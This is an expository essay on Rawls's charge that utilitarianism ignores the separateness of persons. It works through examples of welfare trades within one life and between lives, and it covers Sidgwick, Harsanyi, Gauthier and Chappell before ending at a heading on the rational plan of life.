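# Rawls on Balancing Gains and Losses Within One Life and Between Lives

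## The question and the ideas it rests on

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) argued that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one large person. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that judges acts and institutions by the total happiness they produce. Rawls thought it had long dominated English-speaking political thought, and he wrote his book to supply an alternative. A person may sensibly accept a loss today for the sake of a larger gain later. According to Rawls, utilitarians apply the same reasoning to cases where one person bears the loss and someone else receives the gain.

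A small numerical example shows the dispute. In the first version, Ann gives up 3 units of welfare today and gains 5 next year, perhaps by spending a bad afternoon at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache. In the second, Ann again loses 3 today, but the 5 units next year go to Ben, whom she has never met. Both versions of this 3-for-5 trade produce a net gain of 2, yet most people find the first sensible and want a justification for the second.

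Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person, whether measured by pleasure, satisfied desires, or something else. Balancing means accepting a loss for the sake of a larger gain. It is intrapersonal when the same person loses and gains, and interpersonal when one person loses and another gains. Ann balances intrapersonally when she goes to the dentist, while anyone who approves the trade between Ann and Ben because 5 is more than 3 balances interpersonally.

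The units measure welfare and not money, which matters more than it may seem. If someone took 30 dollars from Ann and gave 50 to a much richer Ben, one might well object that Ann would miss her 30 more than Ben would enjoy his 50. That would be a reasonable objection, but it would show only that the welfare numbers were wrong. In the 3-for-5 trade the figures already include such effects, along with Ann's resentment if she finds out and any worry the episode causes other people. Whatever unease remains about the second version is unease about a trade that really does leave more welfare in the world. (The example also assumes that Ann's units and Ben's are comparable. That is a large assumption, though a utilitarian needs it anyway.)

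### The utilitarian sum

Rawls took his version of the theory from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom he credited with perhaps its clearest statement. Right conduct, according to Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, is whatever produces the greatest happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness the conduct affects. By greatest happiness Sidgwick meant the largest surplus of pleasure over pain, with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. Put welfare in place of pleasure and classical utilitarianism becomes a short formula. Let *w*(*i*, *t*) stand for the welfare of person *i* at time *t*. Then the value of an option is

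*W* = Σᵢ Σₜ *w*(*i*, *t*),

that is, the sum over all persons and all times, and the right option is the one with the largest *W*. Applied to the two trades, with every entry showing a change from how things would otherwise have gone, the formula gives this:

| | Ann, today | Ann, next year | Ben, next year | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade within one life | −3 | +5 | 0 | +2 |
| Trade between two lives | −3 | 0 | +5 | +2 |

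The 5 has moved one column to the right, and the sum is unchanged. The formula treats the line between Ann's columns and Ben's the same as the line between Ann's today and Ann's next year. Rawls said the striking feature of the utilitarian view is that the distribution of satisfactions among individuals matters only indirectly, just as it matters only indirectly how one man spreads his satisfactions over time. Distribution matters only because it can affect the size of the total and because a more equal distribution can break a tie. Switching from total to average welfare changes nothing here, since the same people exist under every option and dividing by a fixed number preserves the ranking.

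Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague and libertarian critic, set the theory out in a slightly different grid. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) gave each option a row and each individual a single column, with one number for everything the option does to that individual. The dentist trade doesn't show in this grid, because Ann's loss and gain are already combined into the +2 in her cell. The trade with Ben still shows, as −3 in one cell and +5 in the next. A critic of utilitarianism can therefore accept the numbers in the cells and object only to adding them along the row. This is roughly Rawls's objection. He therefore relies on the idea that the arithmetic inside each cell is harmless, and some of his critics deny that as well.

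### Rawls's complaint

Rawls's alternative is a thought experiment called the original position. People agree on the principles that will govern their society from behind what he called a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own class, talents, or even their idea of a good life. Rawls held that whatever they agree on will be fair, because nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for all, and would allow social and economic inequalities only where these benefit everyone, particularly the worst off. They would reject utilitarianism, he thought, because nobody concerned to protect their own interests has reason to accept a lasting loss merely to increase total welfare.

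According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the economist John Harsanyi had argued in 1953 that rational people who did not know who they would be should maximize average welfare. On that reasoning, the second trade looks attractive from behind the veil. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to turn out to be Ann or Ben expects half of −3 plus half of +5, which is +1. Rawls replied that the veil leaves people no objective basis for such odds, and that they have fundamental interests they would not gamble with. That reply has long been debated. But Rawls also made a complaint against utilitarianism before he had settled what people would choose in the original position. He admitted at that stage that, for all he had shown, they might choose the principle of utility.

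Rawls's often-quoted complaint is that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism was to extend the principle of choice for one person to society as a whole, and that this extension works only by merging many people into one. He objected that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Because a society consists of many people with separate aims, we should not expect the principle that suits a single person to suit a society.

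Elsewhere in the book Rawls wrote of the "separateness of life and experience", an idea philosophers now call "the separateness of persons". The name covers both a fact and an argument based on it. The fact, as Dennis McKerlie (1988) stated it, is that different people live different lives, and each life consists of experiences that the other lives do not share. Nobody on either side denies this. The argument is that because each person has only one life to live, there is a reason against balancing across people as if they were one person. Philosophers disagree about this use of the fact. McKerlie pointed out that Rawls thought the separateness of persons supports egalitarianism while Nozick thought it supports individual rights, though both thought it counts against utilitarianism. More recently Chappell (2025), in *Separate people have independent value*, has used it to defend utilitarianism.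 He argues that only a view on which five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one fully respects the fact that each of them is a separate person.

The idea is nearly a commonplace, but it is also rather obscure. Adler (2016), in *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, calls it a truism in writing on distributive justice since Rawls that justice respects the separateness of persons. Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, finds that existing accounts of violating the separateness of persons are often unclear, or identify only features that a more careful consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their outcomes) could give up. The difficulty is probably partly that people answer several different questions about the 3-for-5 trade at once.

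### Three questions about the trade

The first question is whether it makes a moral difference, in itself, that the 5 go to Ben and not to Ann. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes in a footnote, thought it does not. If it is rational for Smart to choose the pain of the dentist to prevent his own toothache, he asked, why is it not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones when that is the only way to spare Robinson an equal toothache? Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, hold the opposite view, that the moral weight of a change in someone's welfare has to shift when we move from trades within a life to trades between lives.

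Believers in the contrast claim only that the fact that 5 exceeds 3 seems to be justification enough in Ann's own case, at least as far as her welfare goes, but not in the case with Ben. There, something more seems to be needed, perhaps Ben's need or a scheme that Ann could have agreed to. They need not hold that every trade between people is wrong. Taxing the rich to help the poor imposes a cost on some for the benefit of others, and *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner 2023) reports the philosopher David Brink's observation that Rawls's own principles often demand uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy.

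If the contrast is real, it still needs an explanation. Nozick gave the one that most people think of first. When people go to the dentist, diet, or save for their old age, the person who bears the burden also gets the benefit. But he argued that there is no "social entity" that makes a sacrifice for its own later benefit. There are only individual people, and using one of them for the sake of others uses him and benefits them. This explains the contrast by compensation. If the later gain is Ann's, she gets her 3 back with 2 on top, but if it goes to Ben, she gets nothing. Chappell and Meissner answer that Ben too is an individual with only one life to live. They say that anyone who concludes that his gain cannot justify Ann's loss because she is a different person is assuming that other people's good ought not to matter to her, which is egoism. Their reply has force against the view that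 compensation is always necessary, but much less against the weaker view that its absence leaves Ann with a complaint that others must answer.

A rival explanation appeals to how well off people are. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a theory can add benefits across people and still be compatible with the separateness of persons, provided it gives priority to the worse off. The two explanations can look alike, but they differ if Ben is much worse off than Ann will be at any point in her life. On the compensation account, this improves nothing for Ann, who still bears a loss and gets nothing back. On the priority account, the trade with Ben is now better than the trade within Ann's own life, because 5 units count for more when they go to him. Forming a view about this case is therefore a first step in choosing between the explanations.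 However, Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that giving priority to the worse off also fails to take the distinction between persons seriously, in ways strikingly parallel to utilitarianism's failure.

The example as first told doesn't address who may make a trade within a life, because its two versions differ in more than who receives the 5 units. In the first, Ann *gives up* 3, while in the second she *loses* them, which naturally suggests that somebody takes them. We can vary these differences separately. If Ann freely gives up 3 so that Ben may have 5, hardly anyone will think that she has been wronged. Now suppose that Ann is again the beneficiary but has no choice. Her brother, who has access to her bank account, cancels the holiday she has been looking forward to and pays the money into her pension. She loses 3 now and will gain 5 when she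 is old.

The numbers are the same as in the dentist trade. Ann both loses and gains, and she is fully compensated. If the contrast is real, and if compensation explains it, then the brother has avoided the wrong of making Ann bear a loss for a good that only somebody else enjoys. But Ann can still make a different objection, that it was her holiday and her decision. Otsuka's article contains a related case, a diversion into a person's own pension fund, and Otsuka allows in a note that one might regard it as paternalistic, meaning that it overrides a person's choice for that person's own good.

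The texts that made the contrast famous are more careful than many summaries of them about who does the balancing. In the innocent case, Rawls describes a person who is free to balance *his own* losses against his own gains, and people who impose a sacrifice on *themselves*. That passage covers only what Ann herself may do. Rawls discusses what others may do on her behalf some two hundred pages later, under separate and fairly strict conditions. Nozick is more explicit. He says that his argument from separate lives yields a ban on sacrificing one person to benefit another, and that "further steps would be needed" to reach a ban on using force for a person's own benefit.

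The conclusion that the brother may act also needs further premises. A utilitarian can argue that only welfare counts, so who decides matters only through its effects, and the brother acts rightly if he has calculated correctly and had no better option. But that argument does not depend on the contrast between one life and two. Someone who rejects the utilitarian sum because it ignores the line between Ann and Ben does not yet have a view about the brother. To reach one, they would have to say what gives Ann authority over her own later good and when, if ever, she can lose it.

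## How a rule for one person becomes a rule for society

Rawls found the reasoning he attributed to utilitarians attractive, and he stated it sympathetically before he attacked it. Set out in steps, this extension argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who affects nobody else acts properly in pursuing their own greatest good, and so may accept a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later.
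2. A person's welfare consists of the satisfactions they experience at different moments of their life.
3. A society's welfare consists, in much the same way, of the satisfied desires of its members.
4. A principle that is rational for one person is right for a group of people.
5. Therefore a society should arrange its institutions so as to produce the largest total of satisfaction.

The numbering isn't Rawls's, and in his text the fourth step is a question: why shouldn't a society act on the same principle that a person acts on? Anyone who wants to stop short of the conclusion is left to explain why. The question is a good one, because if Ann's life is a series of better and worse moments, and her society is a collection of better and worse lives, then someone who adds up the moments but refuses to add up the lives should be able to justify the difference.

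Still, the first premise changes during the argument. Rawls begins with a person who is *free* to balance losses against gains, but a few sentences later he describes advancing one's own welfare as far as possible as *the* principle for an individual. Hardly anyone denies that Ann may go to the dentist, but more people would deny that she must always do whatever is best for her on the whole. If only the freedom carries over to society, the conclusion should be that a society *may* make such trades, which is much weaker than saying that justice consists in making them.

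The first premise also requires that Ann affect nobody else. This condition makes the premise very hard to reject, because only Ann could complain about an act that affects only her. A whole society meets the condition almost automatically, since nearly everyone it could affect already belongs to it. But in the trade with Ben, Ann still ends up 3 units worse off, and she may well complain.

### The impartial spectator

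A single person has more or less one set of desires and chooses for herself, but a society contains many conflicting sets of desires, and nobody has all of them. According to Rawls, utilitarians address this problem by imagining an impartial sympathetic spectator, a judge whom he associated with David Hume and Adam Smith.

Rawls began with the idea that a social system is right if an ideally rational and impartial observer who knew all the relevant facts would approve of it. He had no objection to this definition, under which the observer might approve of Rawls's own principles of justice. The utilitarian result comes from a further assumption about psychology, which he took from Hume. On this assumption, approval is a special kind of pleasure, which the observer feels because sympathy reproduces in him the pleasures and pains of the people he observes. He imagines himself in each person's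 place in turn. The imagined pains cancel the imagined pleasures, and the strength of his approval matches whatever is left over. He therefore approves most strongly of the arrangement with the greatest net sum of satisfaction, which is the one classical utilitarianism recommends.

Suppose he considers the trade between Ann and Ben. He imagines being Ann and feels the loss of 3, then imagines being Ben and feels the gain of 5, and he comes out 2 ahead. For him it is just like going to the dentist. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis, whom Rawls cites here, wrote of going through everyone's experiences one after another, and we can express this as a change of index. When Ann considers only her own life, she adds over times:

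*V*(Ann) = Σₜ *w*(Ann, *t*).

The spectator treats each pair of a person and a time as one more moment, *s* = (*i*, *t*), in a single very long life:

*W* = Σₛ *w*(*s*).

This is the same *W* as in the utilitarian formula, written with one summation sign instead of two, and it now has the form of the rule Ann uses for herself. The relabelling doesn't change the total, but the person who lives the long life is imaginary. Ann experiences the bad moment in it and Ben experiences the good one, so no real person experiences both.

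The spectator combines everybody's desires into a single system, which Rawls called conflating all persons into one. An ideal legislator then adjusts the rules of society to satisfy that system as far as possible. Rawls compared the legislator to a business owner working out how to maximize profit, or a shopper deciding what to buy. In each case a single set of desires determines the best use of limited means, so the decision is a matter of efficient administration. He thought it curious that utilitarianism has a reputation for individualism. Utilitarians defended personal liberty and held that the good of society consists of advantages to individuals, but Rawls argued that they then merged those individuals into one.

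To see how much the classical view depended on the conflation, Rawls removed it but kept the benevolence. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he imagined a benevolent person who knows that he is about to split into all the members of society, each with their own experiences and memories. Because this person will become all of them, he isn't gambling on which one he will be. Rawls admitted that it is unclear what principles he would choose for their society, even leaving aside puzzles about personal identity. But Rawls thought his own principles now looked more plausible than the principle of utility, and he took this as a sign that conflation lies at the root of the classical view.

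This is only suggestive. Someone who is about to become both Ann and Ben, and who cares equally about both, might still decide that a gain of 5 for one of them is worth a loss of 3 for the other. But he can't tell himself that he will be better off on balance, since after the split nobody will have both the loss and the gain.

### The evidence that utilitarians reason this way

Rawls's evidence that actual utilitarians reached the theory by this route is mostly in one long footnote, and it is more mixed than his confident main text suggests. The clearest statement he knew of came from Lewis, who openly conflated persons. Lewis held in 1946 that we should assess value to several people as if "their several experiences of value were included in that of a single person." But Rawls added that Lewis used the idea only to explain what social value is, and that Lewis's theory of right action was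 not utilitarian.

Smart certainly drew the inference from one person to society. His question about the dentist, in which Jones suffers so that Robinson may avoid a toothache, seems to state the extension argument in one sentence, and Rawls said that it puts the point neatly. In the revised text of his essay, which appeared in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart asks the question in reply to Rawls's 1958 article "Justice as Fairness", where he found the suggestion that we should maximize happiness only if we do so fairly. He adds that we continually have to inflict suffering on good and happy people in the general interest, in war, in mining and in the fight against disease. Yet he calls the question a "rhetorical objection" and concedes that it can be no more than that. He says Rawls's principle could perhaps fit into a restrained deontological system, one in which some duties do not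 derive from good consequences. Smart based his utilitarianism on an appeal to benevolence, together with clear thinking about concepts and facts.

Even so, Smart moves easily between one person and many. A page or so later he considers an action that would give Smith a four-fifths chance of eating ice cream and a one-fifth chance of toothache. He evaluates it by picturing five people just like Smith, four of them eating ice cream and one with toothache. This is a convenient way of handling probabilities if you already add welfare across people. But if you don't, letting Smith run a risk for his own pleasure is very different from giving one person in five a toothache so that the other four can have ice cream.

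Rawls gives only a page reference for R. M. Hare, the Oxford moral philosopher. Rawls thought the conflation of all desires into one system was implicit in the work of the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, who compared the mechanics of the heavens with a "mécanique sociale" and hoped to base both on a principle of maximum energy, with the energy of pleasure maximized in the social case. Rawls also conceded that, to his knowledge, none of the classical writers had clearly asserted this conflation.

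Rawls found only hints of this step from one person to society in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, chiefly in one passage about how we form the idea of universal good. Sidgwick wrote that we form the notion of one person's good on the whole by comparing and integrating the goods that follow one another in that person's consciousness, and that we form the notion of universal good in the same way, by comparing and integrating the goods of all individuals. But he did not derive the principle for everyone from the principle for one person. He thought he could see directly that a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good, which is his axiom of prudence. He thought he could see just as directly that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. From this second claim, together with the claim that a rational being should aim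 at good generally, he inferred a duty of benevolence. His case for benevolence would therefore stand even if someone rejected prudence altogether.

Sidgwick also tested the idea against ordinary opinion. He was confident that a plain man would say no without hesitation if asked whether it would be morally right to seek his own happiness when this meant sacrificing the greater happiness of someone else, with no gain to any third person. Perhaps he would, but he could give that answer without imagining that he and the other person are one.

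Rawls does have a case against Sidgwick. Sidgwick introduced both principles by considering the similar parts of a "Mathematical or Quantitative Whole", which already assumes that each person's good relates to universal good as each moment relates to a life. Rawls's evidence therefore supports the claim that utilitarians used the same arithmetic for a life and for a society, but it gives much less support to the claim that they arrived at this method by merging everyone into a single person.

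Rawls acknowledged precedents for the diagnosis. He cited Ralph Barton Perry's *General Theory of Value* (1926), in which Perry distinguished the principle that integrates a person from the principle that integrates a society, and accused the sociologist Émile Durkheim, among others, of overlooking the difference. Rawls also cited *Practical Reasoning* (1963) by the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, who later pursued the matter in an exchange with Harsanyi.

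### Whether the diagnosis refutes the doctrine

Rawls argues that a society shouldn't act like one person because the two are different kinds of thing, so we shouldn't expect one principle to suit both. This is a fair answer to someone who relies on the analogy alone, who now has to show that the difference between one person and many doesn't matter here. But it doesn't show that utilitarianism is false, because very different things can come under the same principle. A person and a bank differ in almost every way, but both ought to pay their debts. Rawls still has to say what about separate people counts against adding up their gains and losses.

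Rawls said that the extension argument was not the only way to arrive at utilitarianism, and he found suggestions in Bentham and Edgeworth of a more roundabout derivation from a contract. When he denies that utilitarianism is individualistic, he adds that this holds at least when people reach it by the more natural course of reflection, so his claim is about one way of reaching the doctrine. His famous sentence about the distinction between persons is less careful. It has no such qualification and reads as a judgment on utilitarianism itself.

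The difference matters because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If a student misreads an exam question but still gets the right answer, pointing out her mistake takes away her reason for the answer without making it wrong. By showing the flaw in the extension argument, Rawls removes one support for utilitarianism. That would defeat utilitarianism only if it had no other supports, or if they depended on the same mistake.

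There are others. In *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, edited by Miller and Williams (1982), Henry West defends a reading of John Stuart Mill on which each person's happiness is a good located in that person, and the general happiness is all of these goods taken together. Nobody has to desire everyone's happiness, so this reading doesn't need a spectator. But West's account concerns only what is good, and leaves open whether we ought always to produce as much of it as possible.

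Harsanyi had an argument that goes all the way, and Gauthier examines it in the same book. Suppose each person's preferences are consistent in the sense decision theorists use, so that a numerical utility function *Uᵢ* can represent them, including their preferences among gambles. Suppose that moral preferences, meaning someone's impartial views about what is best for society, are consistent in the same sense. Suppose finally that an option is morally better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi proved that moral preferences must then follow a weighted sum,

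*W* = Σᵢ *aᵢUᵢ*, with every weight *aᵢ* greater than zero.

The theorem does not determine the weights, but with equal weights and comparable units it yields the utilitarian sum. It does not rely on sympathy or an imaginary observer, and Gauthier accepts that it is valid.

Gauthier rejects the premise that moral preferences must have the same structure as one person's preferences. Harsanyi defended the premise in a written comment on Gauthier's paper, using the example of Jimmy Carter, then US President. Rationality requires Carter to rank his options consistently when he acts as a private individual, and Harsanyi asked whether it doesn't equally require this when he acts as President. This is very close to the question in the extension argument, and Gauthier's answer is close to Rawls's. Gauthier says the President should be just as rational in office, but should reason as an arbitrator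 between people whose preferences conflict. An arbitrator looks for a fair compromise, so he needs to identify the best option or options but not necessarily rank the rest.

Gauthier illustrates the disagreement with two options. One gives 0 units of utility to one person and 2 to another, and the other gives each of them 1. Harsanyi has to be indifferent between them. He argued that an extra dollar may be worth less to someone who already has plenty, but that it makes no sense to say this of an extra unit of utility, since utility already measures what things are worth to people. Gauthier agrees when only one person is involved. Between two people, he says, an extra unit might keep its value to the recipient while its moral importance falls, because different people have independent claims to satisfaction in a way that one person's various preferences do not. He says the claim that ethics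 should maximize a single quantity "must be the utilitarian's conclusion, and not his premise."

Rawls's diagnosis therefore applies more widely than one might expect, since something like the extension from one person to society appears even in an argument without a spectator. But Harsanyi's premise is not obviously a mistake. Perhaps anyone who repeatedly chooses on behalf of other people should have a consistent ranking of the options, whatever the options are about. Gauthier's arbitrator is an alternative, but Gauthier would need further arguments to show that it is the right one.

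### Counting each person separately

Some utilitarians reply more directly that their view never required fusing people into one. Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, asks us to imagine Connie, a consequentialist who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. The total value will be the same whichever she saves, so she is completely indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that Connie is making a deep moral mistake. We treat money as interchangeable because we want it only for what it brings, and Connie treats the victims in the same way, as if they mattered only for what they add to a total, when she ought to feel torn between them.

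He thinks Connie's mistake is to believe that only total welfare is valuable in itself. He calls this view token-monistic utilitarianism and recommends a token-pluralistic version, on which Ann's welfare and Ben's are separate goods, each worth wanting for its own sake. The two versions can agree about which acts are right, but they call for different attitudes. Someone who has to invest 5 dollars to earn 10 has nothing to regret. But if Ann loses 3 so that Ben can gain 5, the pluralist thinks that Ben's gain outweighs Ann's loss without cancelling it, and still regrets the loss for Ann's sake.

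This gives the utilitarian a version of Rawls's contrast. Chappell suggests that we may find, on reflection, that we see one person's interests at different times as interchangeable, but not the interests of different people. He stays neutral on whether we should. If we do see them this way, there is something to regret in the trade with Ben but not in the dentist trade, though a utilitarian can approve of both.

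The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the fused version of utilitarianism is a straw man. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes his reasoning that total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so if the total is valuable in itself, each person's welfare must be too. But a part can matter merely for its contribution to a whole. A ten-dollar bill is part of its owner's wealth, and the owner wouldn't mind exchanging it for another. In Chappell's own example, he is indifferent between equally pleasant massages for his left foot and his right, because he wants the pleasure, whichever foot it comes from. So caring about a total differs from caring about each thing in it. Lazar's doubt is also awkward for Rawls, because the charge of conflation applies only to utilitarians who hold the fused view, and there may be hardly any.

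Separate concern for each person is easier to imagine in Connie's case than in a legislature's. Nobody can have a distinct desire for the welfare of each of fifty million strangers. Chappell accepts this, but says that a general desire for the welfare of unknown people can stand in for the particular desires we would have if we knew about them all. That seems reasonable, but it means that a utilitarian legislator, who makes the sort of decisions Rawls was writing about, will mostly work with a total.

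*Two Dogmas of Deontology* (Norcross 2008) divides the objection into a claim about value and a claim about right action. The claim about value is that we can't add up different people's good to find how good an outcome is. John Taurek defended a radical view of this kind, on which we have no moral reason to prefer one person's death to the deaths of five, or even of five million. Norcross thinks the claim about value is untenable, and Rawls's complaint doesn't seem to depend on it.

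The claim about right action is that a larger sum need not make an act right. Norcross's notes describe two rescues devised by Philippa Foot. In the first, we can save either five people from drowning or one person drowning somewhere else. In the second, we can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Many people would save the five in the first case but refuse to in the second. Norcross replies that such objections rely on distinctions whose moral significance almost all consequentialists deny, such as that between killing and letting die. He concludes that the separateness of persons poses no special threat to consequentialists.

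He may be right that much of the dispute is an old one under a newer name. But denying that a distinction matters doesn't show that it is unimportant. Rawls also may not need the distinction between killing and letting die, since he was asking what rules people could agree to for their common institutions.

Rawls's best answer starts from an observation about benevolence. If you love several people and their interests conflict, loving them doesn't settle what you should do. "Benevolence is at sea," he wrote, as long as its many loves are in opposition. A utilitarian who cares about each person separately has the same problem. If everyone's desires belonged to a single spectator, it would be obvious why he should satisfy as many of them as possible, much as it is obvious why Ann should prefer 5 to 3 for herself. Without the spectator, the utilitarian has one concern for Ann and another for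 Ben. Adding their welfare together is one way to decide between them, but it now needs its own defence.

The utilitarian defence, which is roughly Sidgwick's, is that Ann and Ben matter equally, so a unit of welfare for one counts as much as a unit for the other, and 5 is more than 3. Rawls would reply that this "mistakes impersonality for impartiality." We can think of impartiality from the standpoint of an observer who cares equally about everyone, or from the standpoint of the people in dispute. On the second view, those people have to settle on the principles for judging their competing claims, and whoever judges between them acts as their agent.

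This also explains why regret is not enough. Chappell and Meissner compare the utilitarian to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. The art lover values every painting and is sorry to lose this one, but thinks the sacrifice is worth it. A painting has no view about the exchange, whereas Ann can accept that the official who took her 3 units is sorry and still ask why she should have agreed to a rule that allowed it.

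Ben can ask a similar question about a rule that lets Ann keep her 3 but leaves him without his 5. Rawls can't reply that respecting separate people means never sacrificing one of them for another. Chappell points out that this reply would make the objection trivial, since it assumes the rights that utilitarians deny. It also wouldn't fit Rawls's own principles, which sometimes require the better off to give things up. He needs an argument that people who had to agree on a rule would reject the principle of utility, and he had not yet given one when he accused utilitarians of ignoring the distinction between persons. Without that argument, a utilitarian can say that Ann might well have agreed to the rule under which she lost.

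## What is rational for one person: Sidgwick's prudence and Rawls's plan of life

The extension argument begins with the claim that Ann acts properly in pursuing her own greatest good when she affects nobody else. This leaves open how the good of a whole life depends on the good of its parts. On that question, Sidgwick and Rawls agreed that the date of a benefit is irrelevant in itself, but they disagreed about much else.

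### Hereafter and now

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, wanted moral principles that are self-evident without being empty. He thought "One ought to aim at one's own good" failed this test because "good" may simply mean whatever one ought to aim at. The idea of a person's good *on the whole* adds an equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life. He stated this axiom of prudence as "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Its practical version is that one should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, which is the usual temptation, but the words "nor more" also cover the miser who always puts enjoyment off. Sidgwick found the axiom as self-evident as the rule that adding equals to equals gives equals, though he later allowed that someone might ask why they should care about their own future at all.

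The words "as such" allow many ordinary reasons to treat times differently. If Ann has only an even chance of getting her 5 units next year, their expected value is 2.5, and she may sensibly keep the 3 she has today. She may also care more about a week ten years from now than about this week, if by then she will have more means or a greater capacity for happiness. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, points out that such adjustments apply the axiom. Someone whose money will buy more welfare in the prime of life has a reason to save it until then.

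The axiom excludes only timing itself as a reason to give something more or less weight. Sidgwick used it to correct Jeremy Bentham, who had listed intensity, duration, certainty and nearness as four things that matter in valuing a pleasure or pain. Sidgwick kept the first three but thought nearness mattered only because near things are usually more certain. He said that his feelings a year from now should matter as much to him as his feelings in the next minute, if he could forecast them equally well.

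A person's good on the whole is harder to define. Sidgwick considered defining it as what they would now desire and seek if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and adequately imagined what they would be like. He wanted a definition this demanding because bad habits can change people's desires until they no longer want anything better, and he thought it all the worse for someone to live out their days as a contented pig in this way. A person's good therefore can't be just whatever they choose and never regret. Nor can it be whatever they happen to want, since people often get what they want and find it disappointing.

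Sidgwick called this definition intelligible and admissible, but he preferred to define her good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and she considered only her own existence. Suppose that Ann is fully informed and vividly imagines the weeks of toothache, but still cares more about avoiding a bad afternoon today. Skipping the dentist might then be good for her on the whole under the first definition, but not under the second, because equal regard for all the moments of one's life is part of what Sidgwick meant by being reasonable.

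### Equal weight without adding

Sidgwick thought that his picture of a person's good as a mathematical whole suited any view of what is good for people, not only his own view that it is pleasure. The picture does not imply that equal concern for the parts means making their sum as large as possible, although it is very natural to think so if you accept the picture.

Suppose Ann is choosing between two careers, and we divide her life after the choice into two equal periods. If she becomes a dancer, she will have 9 units of welfare in the first period and, after an injury, 1 in the second. If she becomes a teacher, she will have 4 and then 5. We can write these lives as (9, 1) and (4, 5). To test whether a rule for ranking them ignores dates, we can swap the two periods in each life and see whether the ranking changes.

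| Rule | (9, 1) | (4, 5) | Reversed: (1, 9) | Reversed: (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two periods | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Look only at the worst period | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Add, but count the second period at half weight | 9.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

Dancing wins under the first rule, 10 to 9, and teaching wins under the second, 4 to 1. Reversing the order of both lives changes neither result. It changes the winner only under the third rule, which discounts what comes later. Temporal neutrality therefore excludes the third rule but doesn't settle the choice between the other two, so Ann can give her later years the same weight as her earlier ones and still not know which career is better for her.

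The same is true of the 3-for-5 trade. Suppose Ann would have 4 today and 4 next year without the dentist, and 1 and 9 with the dentist. Going raises her total from 8 to 10 but lowers her worst period from 4 to 1. If she cared only about protecting her worst period, she would refuse to go. She would also refuse to give up 3 units next year for 5 today, so she isn't favouring the present. Her refusal fits the axiom that later counts the same as now, but it seems to break Sidgwick's practical version, since she keeps a smaller present good and loses a greater future one. He could reply that anyone who thinks like this doesn't really regard the 5 as the greater good. That reply would remove the conflict, but the practical version would then no longer require Ann to add up her good across the two years.

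Protecting the worst period of a life is an unattractive rule for deciding whether to go to the dentist. If the periods are single afternoons, the rule would forbid almost anything unpleasant that is worth doing. But the problem with the rule is how it combines the parts of a life, and anyone who defends adding them up needs an argument about how they should be combined.

Sidgwick based his own argument on hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only ultimate good. He said that measuring happiness as a surplus of pleasure over pain requires every pleasure and pain to have a definite size relative to the others, so that a mild pleasure that lasted long enough would equal a shorter, more intense one. It also requires a neutral point between pleasure and pain from which to measure both. He knew that people disputed the first assumption, including the writer Edmund Gurney, who had argued that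 no amount of moderate pain can equal extreme torture. Sidgwick replied that this didn't match his own experience, and that even very cautious people don't accept enormous amounts of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony.

These assumptions may be correct, but they don't follow from the axiom of prudence. Sidgwick himself could see no logical connection between the axiom and the claim that pleasure is the sole ultimate good. Brink marks the gap by using "temporal impartiality" for equal concern in general, which might mean equal shares for each period or making the worst period as good as possible. He keeps "temporal neutrality" for the more demanding view that one should give up a nearer good whenever doing so brings a greater good later. Someone who goes from ignoring dates to accepting every 3-for-5 trade within a life has moved from impartiality to neutrality.

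### Rawls on time preference

Rawls accepted Sidgwick's axiom for the individual. He thought it irrational for a person to have what economists call a "pure time preference", which means caring less about something merely because it is further off. Such a person fails to see all the moments of their life as equally parts of it. Like Sidgwick, Rawls allowed for uncertainty and for changes in one's circumstances and capacity for enjoyment.

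Rawls also rejected pure time preference for society, where the issue is how much each generation should save for later ones. He said this needed a different kind of argument, because his principles of justice are not extensions of the principles of rational choice for one person. People in the original position don't know which generation they belong to. If they discount the future because it seems less important now, they have to admit that the present will seem less important later, and they have no reason to use today's discount rather than the future's. They will therefore agree not to discount at all. Pure time preference, which is irrational in a person, is unjust in a society because those now living would be using their position in time to favour their own interests.

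Rawls's treatment of saving also shows that he could give different times equal weight without adding up welfare across them. A society that tried to maximize total welfare over all generations might have to demand extreme sacrifices from the early ones. A utilitarian can soften this result by giving less weight to the welfare of later people, but Rawls thought that such a discount merely reduces the bad effects of a mistaken principle. He instead rejected maximization and required each generation to do its fair share towards establishing just institutions. Once these are secure, justice requires no further net saving.

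It doesn't follow from this that Rawls also rejected maximizing within a single life. To find out whether he did, we have to look at what he thought a good life was.

### The rational plan of life

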